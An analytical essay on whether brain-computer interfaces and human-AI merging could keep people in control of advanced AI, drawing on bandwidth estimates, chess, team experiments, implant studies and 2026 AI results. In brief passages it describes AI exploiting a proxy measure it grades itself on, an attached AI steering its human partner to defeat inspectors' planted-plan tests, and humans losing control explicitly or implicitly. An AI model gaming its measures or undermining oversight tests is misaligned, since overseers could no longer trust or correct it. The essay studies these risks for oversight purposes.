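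Zheng and Meister call the belief that the mind does far more than it can express "the Musk illusion." A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were already happening in the mind and waiting to get out. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second whatever implant he used, and suggest a telephone instead.

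### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of ten bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50, and the result depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on human and animal communication, puts speech at about 39 bits per second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words. But even 50 bits per second would be a tiny rate for a computer. Musk's argument depends on a hidden stream thousands or millions of times faster than speech, while these estimates differ by only about a factor of ten.

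A more serious objection is that the estimate ignores the unconscious control of movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised this with The New York Times (2024), though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight." In 2025, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 main groups of joints that can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second.

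This shows that a body can carry more information than a typist puts into text, but not that a person could choose 465 bits of posture every second, since the joints move together in practiced patterns. Jiang similarly argues that a person turning one face of a Rubik's Cube makes a single decision, and the spinal cord, the fingers and the cube determine the details of the movement. Those details matter to anyone designing an artificial arm, but they would add little to a conversation with an AI about what to do next.

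The strongest objection in Musk's favor is that every measurement so far has used a natural body, or at least a brain that developed with one. Jiang accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist and that only experiments can settle the question. The cube result is limited evidence against such a stream, because the competitor had to remember the cube as well as see it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit, but nobody has yet built an interface good enough to find out.

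An interface could also exceed ten bits per second by reading signals the person has not chosen to express. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, surprise at an error, and words the brain prepares but the person never says. These could help an AI guess what someone wants. But a word that comes to mind may be one of several candidates, and a person may begin to plan an action and then decide against it. Jiang argues that a signal counts as the person's own decision only if the person selects and confirms it, which takes time.

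*Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system that Stanford researchers built to decode silent inner speech from implanted electrodes. To avoid picking up private thoughts, they had the decoder start only when the participant silently thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang." Removing the passphrase would save time and let the device send more bits, but a smaller share of them would be things the person had decided to say. If the link is meant to keep people in charge of an AI, the relevant measure of its speed is the rate of confirmed decisions.

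### Screens, keyboards and cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI support research on improving human intelligence, but they do not think it could let people keep up with unrestrained AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that screens already put information from the internet into the brain. The visual system is good at absorbing words, so an implant would have to not only deliver data but also fit new knowledge into the person's existing beliefs and skills. No one knows how to do this because no one knows the "data format" of thought.

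They add that if scientists did begin to understand this format, AI researchers might use the discovery before anyone had built a better implant. It could then widen the gap between brains and AI instead of narrowing it as intended.

Keyboards and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for sending information out of the brain. *Leverage Laws* (2026) puts the limit on how fast a person can instruct an AI agent near 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech, and notes that voice-to-text software is already approaching it. Neural interfaces might raise the limit, but the paper leaves them out of its analysis.

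Yudkowsky and Soares compare an augmented human with a cyborg horse built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is physically possible, but engineers who could build one could already build the car much more easily. Likewise, even if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers.

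The comparison is persuasive about timing, because surgeons have to work around an existing brain, while engineers can redesign an AI from scratch and give it more hardware. Serruya (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from medicine in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*. Most neurons cannot fire more than about 200 times a second, and connecting them to a faster computer does not speed them up. Serruya compares adding bandwidth to giving a solo violinist more strings in the hope of sounding like an orchestra.

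Supporters of coupling could say that they only ever meant for people to steer an AI, not to match its speed. That goal is less ambitious and needs much less bandwidth.

### Two calculations

The first calculation concerns keeping up. niplav's objection is that an interface offers a constant multiple, while AI continues to improve. Suppose a link is 100 times faster than a keyboard and makes its user 100 times better at keeping pace with AI. Suppose also that AI capability doubles every six months. Doubling something 6.6 times multiplies it by about 100, so the advantage would last for 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years. More generally, an advantage of *k* times lasts for

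*T* × log₂(*k*),

where *T* is the time AI takes to double. Because of the logarithm, large improvements in the link buy surprisingly little time. A link 10,000 times faster than a keyboard would last only twice as long as one that was 100 times faster, or about 6.6 years.

Three years could still be valuable if people used them to solve the alignment problem or to agree on limits. The interface might also improve in that time. But its speed would have to keep doubling as fast as the AI's, and at some point the person's own speed would limit the exchange.

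The assumption that a link 100 times faster makes a person 100 times more effective is also far too generous. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the working day exchanging information with a computer and the rest thinking. Making that exchange 100 times faster shortens the day's work by just under 10 percent, which makes the person about 1.11 times as productive. With AI doubling every six months, that advantage would last about four weeks.

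The second calculation is of how long a person needs to steer an AI. Suppose the AI could carry out any of 2 to the power 100 plans, a number with 31 digits, and the person wants one in particular. Each bit rules out half of the remaining plans, so 100 bits are enough to identify one. At ten bits per second, sending them takes ten seconds. By Zheng and Meister's figures, 100 bits is about 20 words of typed English.

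A very slow link can direct a very powerful machine because the two sides already share a great deal of background. Jiang notes that a short sentence can carry a rich meaning when the listener knows the language, the situation and what the speaker has said before. An AI trained on most of what people have written has much of this background.

The machine has to understand the instruction as the person meant it and then carry it out. If it doesn't, extra bandwidth will not fix the problem, because the AI can ignore a long message as easily as a short one.

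A person can use a 20-word instruction to choose a plan only if they understand the important differences between that plan and the others, which may take months to work out. Most instructions also leave out many details. If a finished plan contains a million bits of detail and the person supplied 100, the AI filled in the other 999,900. Some of these would be trivial, such as the order of items in a list, but others might determine whom the plan benefits and whom it harms.

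### What a faster link can and cannot buy

People whose own connection to the world is damaged benefit most from more bandwidth. Jiang says that a simple BCI may distinguish only a few commands, such as left, right and stop, while a richer one can follow the speed, force and grip of an intended movement and let the person correct it along the way. The richer kind can restore the feeling of being the one who acts. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralyzed people could simply give a robot spoken orders. Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in the question, objects that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing.

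A BCI may also need to record far more information than it sends. Angle compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph so that police can read the few characters on a license plate. Paradromics advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second, but this doesn't contradict the ten-bit estimate because it measures how much information the implant collects, not how much the person expresses. Extra electrodes can make the message more accurate even if the person doesn't express any more information.

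Recording more brain signals cannot replace computation that damaged tissue no longer performs. Serruya describes a surgeon who lost much of his ability to speak, read and write after a stroke destroyed part of his left hemisphere. Current speech implants would not restore his language, because they depend on intact tissue that still produces the signals for speech. Serruya proposes connecting the brain to an outside system that would take over some of the lost computation. If that worked, it would be a step toward expanding what a brain can do, and the benefit would depend more on what the outside system computed than on the speed of the connection.

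For a healthy person supervising an AI, a faster link would save some time on each instruction and leave the hands free. It would help less in emergencies, because an order to stop takes a single bit, which a button can already send. The slow part is noticing that something has gone wrong, and an AI that takes thousands of actions a second could do a great deal of harm before a person noticed.

Understanding what an AI has done is a bigger obstacle than giving it orders. If a group of agents produced a million words of records in a day, a person would need more than 55 hours to read them at 300 words per minute. *Leverage Laws* suggests that there is more room for improvement here, because an AI can present its work as a diagram or dashboard, which can convey far more per second than prose. Zheng and Meister's estimate implies that the viewer would still absorb only a small part of what is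 shown. A good display helps by putting the few facts that matter where the person will see them, but a person or an AI has to choose those facts.

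## Does the human still contribute once the AI is the stronger partner?

A person who sends an AI ten bits a second can steer it, but the steering is useful only if it improves the result. Critics of merging expect that eventually it won't, because the AI half of a merged mind can improve with every new model and extra chip while the brain stays the same. At some point the person may add only delay. Evidence from chess, laboratory experiments and the AI research of 2026 supports this argument more strongly for tasks where a machine can check the answer than for tasks where someone has to judge how good it is.

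### The dead-weight argument

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis based his version of the argument on processing power. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize it, a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the hybrid would barely differ from an AI alone. Kurzweil conceded much of this, since he thought connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

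Processing power is a poor measure of influence, though. The owner of a large company does a tiny fraction of its work but can still decide what it sells. Similarly, a brain that did a billionth of a hybrid's computing might choose the hybrid's goals, as long as the rest of the hybrid kept deferring to it.

Yampolskiy (2020) explains in *On Controllability of AI* why the AI might stop deferring to the human. He expects cyborgs to have some advantages while the attached AI is good only at narrow tasks. As the AI improves and the brain does not, the human part becomes "nothing but a bottleneck" and in practice drops out of joint control, either explicitly or implicitly. Explicit removal would mean disconnecting the person, while implicit removal is harder to see because the person could stay connected and keep approving plans they no longer understood.

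A reply to Musk in The Conversation raises the same worry about what job the brain would do. Early on, people could make the nuanced decisions that algorithms get wrong. In military systems, a person would naturally check that decisions are ethical, but nobody can properly check a decision that rests on more data than a brain can take in.

Yampolskiy assumes that the brain's abilities stay constant. He accepts that genetic enhancement or uploading might change this, but says they would replace humanity with what is essentially a different species. He also says that the person would have nothing of value to offer a superintelligent partner, which is true only if value means performance. An AI may be able to plan a town far better than its residents can, but what counts as a better town depends partly on what the residents want, so they would still have something to contribute. But a competitor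 who does not care what they want can leave them out and finish sooner.

### What competition does to a slow partner

Suppose a person does a tenth of the work on a project, and an AI does the rest 100 times faster than people used to. The person's share still takes 10 percent of the original time and the AI's share takes 0.9 percent, so the pair finishes about nine times faster than people alone. A rival who let the AI do everything at that speed would finish 100 times faster than people alone, and about 11 times faster than the pair, as long as the quality held up.

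According to Amdahl's law in computer science, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) applies the law to AI research, where training a large model takes months and building data centers takes years. Slow steps like these give the person some protection against being removed, because removing them saves a smaller share of the total time when the other steps are slow. If a training run takes 26 weeks, a week of human review beforehand adds only about 4 percent to the schedule.

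Whether the human still contributes matters for safety because merging does not stop other people from building separate AIs, which merged people would then have to contain. Yampolskiy reprints an argument that somebody could build an AI as capable as any safe one, leave out the safeguards and release it. Merged people might still contain that AI if they were stronger than it, but if human-AI pairs perform worse than AI alone, they would be the weaker side.

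People could also lose influence without any AI attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labor and thinking, it weakens controls such as voting and consumer choice, as well as the influence people have because institutions need them. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes and staff its army has a reason to keep them content, and that reason fades if machines do both. Merging with AI would help only while employers, armies and governments got better results from a merged person than from an AI alone.

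### People ahead, pairs ahead, AI ahead

People probably stop contributing at different times in different kinds of work. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), an essay based mostly on the ideas of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, divides this change into three stages in each field. A comment under the essay suggests telling the stages apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project.

| Stage | Who performs best | Best use of $1,000 | Examples from 2023 |
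|---|---|---|---|
| Human period | People, perhaps with a little help from AI | All on human labor | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organizations |
| Cyborg period | Human-AI pairs | Some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | AI; adding a person makes no difference or does harm | All on AI | Chess, Go, shogi |

Under the budget test, a pair can do worse than its AI alone, despite the common objection that the person can always accept whatever the AI suggests. A person who always does so adds nothing, and the money spent on them could have bought more computing. A person who sometimes overrules the AI has to know when to do it, which can be very hard. Suppose the person's idea is better than the AI's in 100 decisions out of 100,000, and they recognize all 100. If they also wrongly overrule the AI in 1 percent of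 the remaining cases, they improve 100 decisions and make 999 worse.

The result changes if some mistakes matter more than others. In the same example, the person is worth keeping if the errors they catch are, on average, more than about ten times as harmful as the errors they introduce. A person who can't improve an AI's ordinary decisions might therefore still be valuable as a guard against rare disasters. Competition might not reward companies for keeping such a person, because a company that removes them looks more efficient until a disaster happens.

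*Cyborg Periods* predicts that much of the most important safety work and many key decisions about deploying AI will fall in the middle stage, when people working with AI are more powerful than people have ever been. If human-AI pairs become good at negotiation and coordination before AI takes over AI research, people might use the time to agree on limits, but they might not get the chance if AI takes over the research first.

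The model makes only loose predictions. It gives no lengths for the stages and allows a field to skip the middle one or never reach the last, so almost any history would fit it. To fix this, the comment with the budget test proposes tracking how much firms in fields such as trading and programming spend on AI and on people. A steady fall in the human share would be a warning that the middle stage was ending.

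### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explains that the machines had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

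In 2005 an online chess tournament let any combination of people and computers enter. Grandmasters with strong machines took part, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were skilled at getting the programs to examine positions deeply and at deciding which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer on its own and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Advocates of human-AI teams have repeated this lesson ever since.

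The advantage did not last. By 2023 *Cyborg Periods* listed chess as a game in which people had become obsolete. Some readers disagreed in the comments, and one linked to a web page suggesting that human-computer pairs still beat chess programs. A defender of the essay replied that the page relied on a 2016 interview and a chart by someone selling financial advice. Ratings do not settle the matter either, because chess programs usually earn theirs against one another on equal hardware. The defender guessed that more computing power could now replace whatever a human added. If so, the budget test would put chess in the AI period.

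Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, provides little evidence either way. Its top games mostly end in draws, so a small benefit from the human would rarely change a result. The safest conclusion is that human-computer pairs were ahead of computers alone for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and that within about another twenty years the benefit of adding a person had become too small to demonstrate.

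Chess probably exaggerates how completely machines can replace people elsewhere, because the rules never change, the goal is settled, and every game ends with a clear result. But chess also gives a reason to doubt that a "good process" will protect people's role for long. The amateurs of 2005 managed several programs and compared their advice, and software can learn to do that too.

### What experiments on pairs found

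*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. This gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the pair did better.

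| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better partner alone. The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment on recognizing birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. People who were good at a task seemed to know when to trust the AI, while people who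 were bad at it seemed to overrule the AI when they should have accepted its answer.

This is close to direct evidence for the dead-weight argument, though the systems tested are now old. In most of the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision. Hardly any divided the task in advance and gave each partner the parts it did best. The positive figure for creative tasks comes from only about a tenth of the effect sizes, and the true average could be zero.

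Later experiments with chatbots found the same pattern in medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to work through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 did barely better than those with only their usual resources, with median scores of 76 and 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group. Users often left out important details and did not always pick up a chatbot's correct suggestion. A faster connection to the brain would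 not obviously have helped, because the users did not know which details were important.

Neither study shows that people necessarily make a better AI's results worse. Training might teach physicians when to defer, and a chatbot could ask more questions. But both improvements work by giving the AI more influence over the result. If the person learns to defer almost every time, the pair may score well while the person has little to do.

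### Mathematics and code in 2026

AI research and mathematics offer a more recent test, although none of the cases is a controlled experiment. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Alpöge started from an approach that combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work toward the right version of the full problem. Claude then moved well ahead of him, using mathematics in which he was not an expert.

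An earlier attempt suggests that his guidance mattered. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but improved a bound in a closely related problem from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude then recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and Alpöge was one of the two staff mathematicians who examined it. But the two attempts came at different times, so better models or more computing could explain some of the difference.

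*Cyborg Takeover* (Soundar and alkjash, 2026) goes further and infers that closely integrated human-AI pairs will probably reach dangerous levels of ability before AI alone does, which would make the pairs themselves a threat. Its evidence is that Alpöge and Claude succeeded before OpenAI. This surprised Soundar and alkjash because OpenAI had a professional mathematics team and a model that mathematicians generally considered stronger. One public list credited about four times as many results to ChatGPT as to Claude. But one success is weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's mathematicians were also working with AI, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of human-AI pair.

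People contributed less to another result from the same company five weeks earlier. 3-SAT is a logic problem that asks whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, can all be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (small pieces of text), and people later helped with the presentation. An OpenAI model reached a similar result independently, so the discovery does not seem to have depended on one unusually capable model.

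If a token is about three-quarters of a word, reading those 14 million tokens at 300 words per minute would take more than 580 hours. A person who insisted on following every step would have been the bottleneck Yampolskiy describes.

People were not needed to verify the Riemann proof line by line either. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks that finished without errors the next day. Other Anthropic staff and Claude soon produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and was still incomplete. Mathematicians may keep studying the proof for its own sake, but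 nobody has to understand it before relying on the result.

Software development still involves people much more often. According to Huxiu, AI made 91.3 percent of the code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026, but only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. The other 88.1 percent involved at least three rounds of human instruction. Huxiu takes this to mean that AI needed people to set direction, correct mistakes or rewrite important parts. The figure shows that people took part, but not that they were needed. Some may have stepped in because of company rules or habit, and some may have made the code worse, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

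Google's account of what this AI-written code achieves has also changed. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so he was still describing a partnership. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI that develops its successor fully autonomously, and says the company is "not there yet." Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but more code doesn't always mean more progress.

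*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google project that shows what work can remain for humans. People chose the problem and wrote the instructions, and an AI then worked alone for 11 hours to find ways of speeding up a large software package. Reviewers accepted two of its optimizations, which cut one kind of delay by about 40 percent in long sessions, and rejected four. Although the package already had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, the engineers still wanted to decide for themselves which changes to keep.

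Huxiu attributes the difference between these fields to whether a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether somebody has won a game or proved a theorem, so an AI can keep trying until it succeeds. No such check exists for whether a research direction is promising or a compromise between values is fair. If developers let an AI grade itself on a substitute measure, it may learn to exploit the measure instead of doing the work well. On this account, people keep contributing longest in fields where success is hard to define.

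That would be encouraging for people who want humans to keep setting goals, but it would not protect them from every separate AI. A machine can quickly check whether it has broken into a computer network, so it may learn to break into networks without human help long before it can judge what a good society would look like.

### Keeping people in the loop by law or custom

People can sometimes keep a job without being the best at it. Human chess survived because tournaments ban computers during play and audiences like watching people. This works because a stronger program elsewhere does not affect a game between two people. A country that kept a person in every military decision would have no such protection against an enemy that did not. Both sides would have to follow the same rule, and each would need a way to check that the other was following it.

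Laws could make removing the person unprofitable, either by forbidding it or by setting a penalty larger than the gain. In the earlier example, the gain was an elevenfold increase in speed, which would tempt many companies to cheat. The law would be much easier to enforce where physical steps already take months. Huxiu reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US law requiring a company that trains a breakthrough model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation. The pause would give people time to examine the model before it affected its successor, though it would not make them more useful to the AI. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule covering every decision, because there are few large training runs.

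Voters might support these restrictions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, writes that handing control of humanity's future to AI is extremely unpopular with the public but mainstream among effective altruists, who have considerable influence in AI companies. Williams, who opposes the idea, cites one writer's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but if the estimate is even roughly right, governments could not rely on AI companies' own norms to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' argument adds some urgency, because voters can impose these restrictions only while their votes still influence government.

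The law would also have to prevent implicit removal, in which a company could satisfy a simple requirement for human approval by hiring people to press a button a thousand times a day. For their approval to mean something, reviewers would need enough time to understand each decision, information that the AI had not selected for them, and the right to refuse without losing their jobs. Inspectors could test reviewers by secretly including flawed plans and counting how many they caught. That test would be much harder to run on a merged person, because the attached AI might recognize the planted plan and prompt its partner to reject it.

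## When a brain and an AI act together, who is in control?

A person can stay connected to an AI and approve everything it does without having any real influence over it. To work out who is in control, it helps to separate three things: causing an action, feeling that one caused it, and being able to stop or change it. All three are usually present when someone picks up a cup, but some can be missing even when no computer is involved. A man who sneezes causes the sneeze but cannot stop it. A woman who presses a disconnected "close door" button in an elevator may feel that she closed the door when a timer did it. A driving instructor with a passenger-side brake pedal can stop the car without driving it or feeling like its driver.

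To stay in control, a person merged with an AI would need at least the ability to stop it. Advocates of merging often promise instead that the AI would feel like part of the person. Research on implants and chatbots suggests that this feeling is a poor guide to whether the person could stop the AI.

### What an AI copilot contributes

In shared control, an AI completes or corrects an action that a person's brain signals have begun. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Three of the four participants had no motor impairments, and the fourth was a man paralyzed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). They wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp, without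 surgery.

Signals from a cap are weak, and the decoder was designed to distinguish only four. The paralyzed man attempted to move his left leg to move a cursor left, his right leg to move it right, and both legs to move it up. He kept still to move it down. In one task, participants had to move the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the AI copilot had a list of the nine places where a target could appear, including the center. It estimated from the cursor's path which one the person wanted and pulled the cursor toward the most likely ones. This made little difference to how soon the cursor first touched the target, but the median time people then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74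 seconds to 0.05 seconds. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, in the final results the paralyzed man hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, and the other participants 2.1 times as fast.

In the other task, participants steered a robotic arm to move colored blocks onto crosses. A camera and a vision model located the blocks and crosses. The arm automatically picked up a block when it was within an inch and put it down when near a cross. The person chose where the arm went, and the AI did all the grasping and releasing.

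The AI's help made a large difference. The paper's supplementary data show that when the task was to move a single block, the paralyzed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it. In a longer task with four blocks, the paralyzed man put 93 percent of the blocks in the right place, taking about six and a half minutes per attempt.

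The participants contributed very little information, since choosing one of nine places takes just over three bits, and the AI did much of the rest. But their choice decided where the cursor went, and they could see what the AI was doing and respond. If the arm picked up the wrong block, they could put the block back and try again. They had something like the instructor's brake because the arm moved slowly, in plain view, and did nothing they could not undo.

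They also depended on the engineers' list of goals. If a participant had wanted to leave the cursor in an empty part of the screen, the copilot would have pulled it toward a target. Lee and colleagues say that for tasks without fixed goals, such as drawing, the system would work as an ordinary BCI with no copilot. Even with fixed goals, the software sometimes made mistakes. In early trials with the paralyzed man, the arm twice failed to release a block over a cross he had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds, but such errors would matter more if the arm were holding a hot drink.

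Lee and colleagues expect later copilots to do much more, such as planning the arm's whole path, and warn that this could reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which a highly automated system outperformed direct control by brain signals, but users still preferred more control. A designer could respond by giving users more control or by making them feel that they had it.

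### How a device can produce the feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action oneself. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied it in a man with a spinal cord injury who had used a brain implant for two years. The implant's 96 channels recorded activity in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. A computer decoded which of four movements he was attempting, such as opening or closing his hand, and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce that movement.

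In half the trials, the researchers made the system do the opposite of what the participant attempted, so the hand closed if he tried to open it. In some trials he only saw the result, on a virtual arm that hid his own. In others he only felt it, through the muscle stimulation. In a third set he received both kinds of feedback, which could disagree. After each of 844 trials, he said whether he had felt in control.

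| What the man saw or felt | Trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|
| Saw the movement he attempted | 93.8% |
| Saw the opposite movement | 5.2% |
| Felt the movement he attempted | 97.5% |
| Felt the opposite movement | 8.8% |
| Saw and felt the movement he attempted | 100% |
| Felt the movement he attempted, but saw the opposite | 68.9% |
| Saw the movement he attempted, but felt the opposite | 52.2% |
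| Saw and felt the opposite movement | 7.6% |

His brain signals triggered the system every time, but whether he felt in control depended mostly on whether the result matched his intention. When sight and touch conflicted, he still felt in control more than half the time. He was no more able to stop the system when he felt in control than when he didn't.

If this holds more generally, an AI that usually delivered what a person wanted would make them feel in charge, whether or not they could overrule it. The third layer of the mind that Urban describes might feel like part of the person just because it worked well. They would discover the limits of their control only when they wanted the AI to do something different.

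Serino and colleagues also found that the device's movements changed the signals it was reading. Before the muscles moved, activity in the man's motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Just afterward, it more closely resembled the movement the device had made. When he felt the device do the opposite of what he wanted, the decoder's output showed weaker evidence for his real intention and stronger evidence for the opposite. This could be a problem for any safeguard that checks the wearer's brain signals for objections, because it might register the effect of the device's own action as the wearer's agreement.

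The study involved one unusually practiced man, and electrical stimulation of the muscles does not feel like natural movement. He may also have learned to recognize particular sensations from the device. So the exact percentages may not apply to other people, though his results were consistent across the three sets of trials.

The feeling of control also depends on brain activity before a movement. EPFL's *Pre-movement alpha oscillations in motor cortex shape sense of agency* (2025) reports that later research, again with a paralyzed implant user, found that certain brain rhythms in this period affected whether the movement felt like the person's own. If a device with write access could alter those rhythms, it might strengthen the wearer's feeling of control without increasing their actual control.

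### Living with an implant

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had lived with an implant that monitored their brain activity and warned them of likely seizures. The implant gave advice but did not stimulate the brain, so the patients always decided what to do next. Some patients felt more confident and more in control of their lives, and one woman came to feel that the device was part of her. But the researchers also found severe distress, a feeling of lost control and a sense of no longer being the same person.

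Since the implants all did the same job, these opposite reactions must have come partly from the patients and their circumstances. Six interviews are too few to establish how common either reaction is, but they show that a device can disturb someone's sense of self without writing anything to the brain, and that designers cannot count on users to experience an implant as their own.

The woman who felt united with her device lost it when the company behind the trial ran out of money. Surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook discuss her case in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) and ask whether taking such a device away could violate a person's rights. Anyone who merged with an AI that runs on a company's computers would face a similar risk, because the company could withdraw or change part of what the person regarded as themselves.

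Devices that stimulate the brain make control harder to assign. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* asks who would be in control if a device continuously read a person's mood and adjusted its stimulation in response. The device's designers might steer the person toward their own goals and call it treatment. The essay recommends keeping a record of every software update that affects stimulation, letting independent experts audit it, and making it possible to return to an earlier version. But an update that altered a patient's mood might also alter their wish to reverse it. A doctor or relative might therefore need the power to start the reversal, and the patient would have to trust them.

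### Handing judgment to a chatbot

People can also give up control through an ordinary keyboard. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, in which users left moral judgments to the AI, or in which users let it decide or carry out actions that depended on their personal values. They measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterward.

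The most serious cases were rare. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for handing over value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for handing over actions in 1 in 6,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Mild forms of each of the three appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

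In one pattern, users asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. The AI supplied emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." They could have rewritten the messages or not sent them, but they had handed over the judgment that might have led them to do so. An off switch has the same weakness, since it protects people only if they can still recognize when to use it.

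User approval was an unreliable guide to the problem, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. According to Anthropic, approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had actually judged or acted against their own values. But it stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. Users who still hold a false belief see nothing to correct, unlike those who regret a message and can behave differently next time. Training models to maximize approval could therefore make this kind of harm more common.

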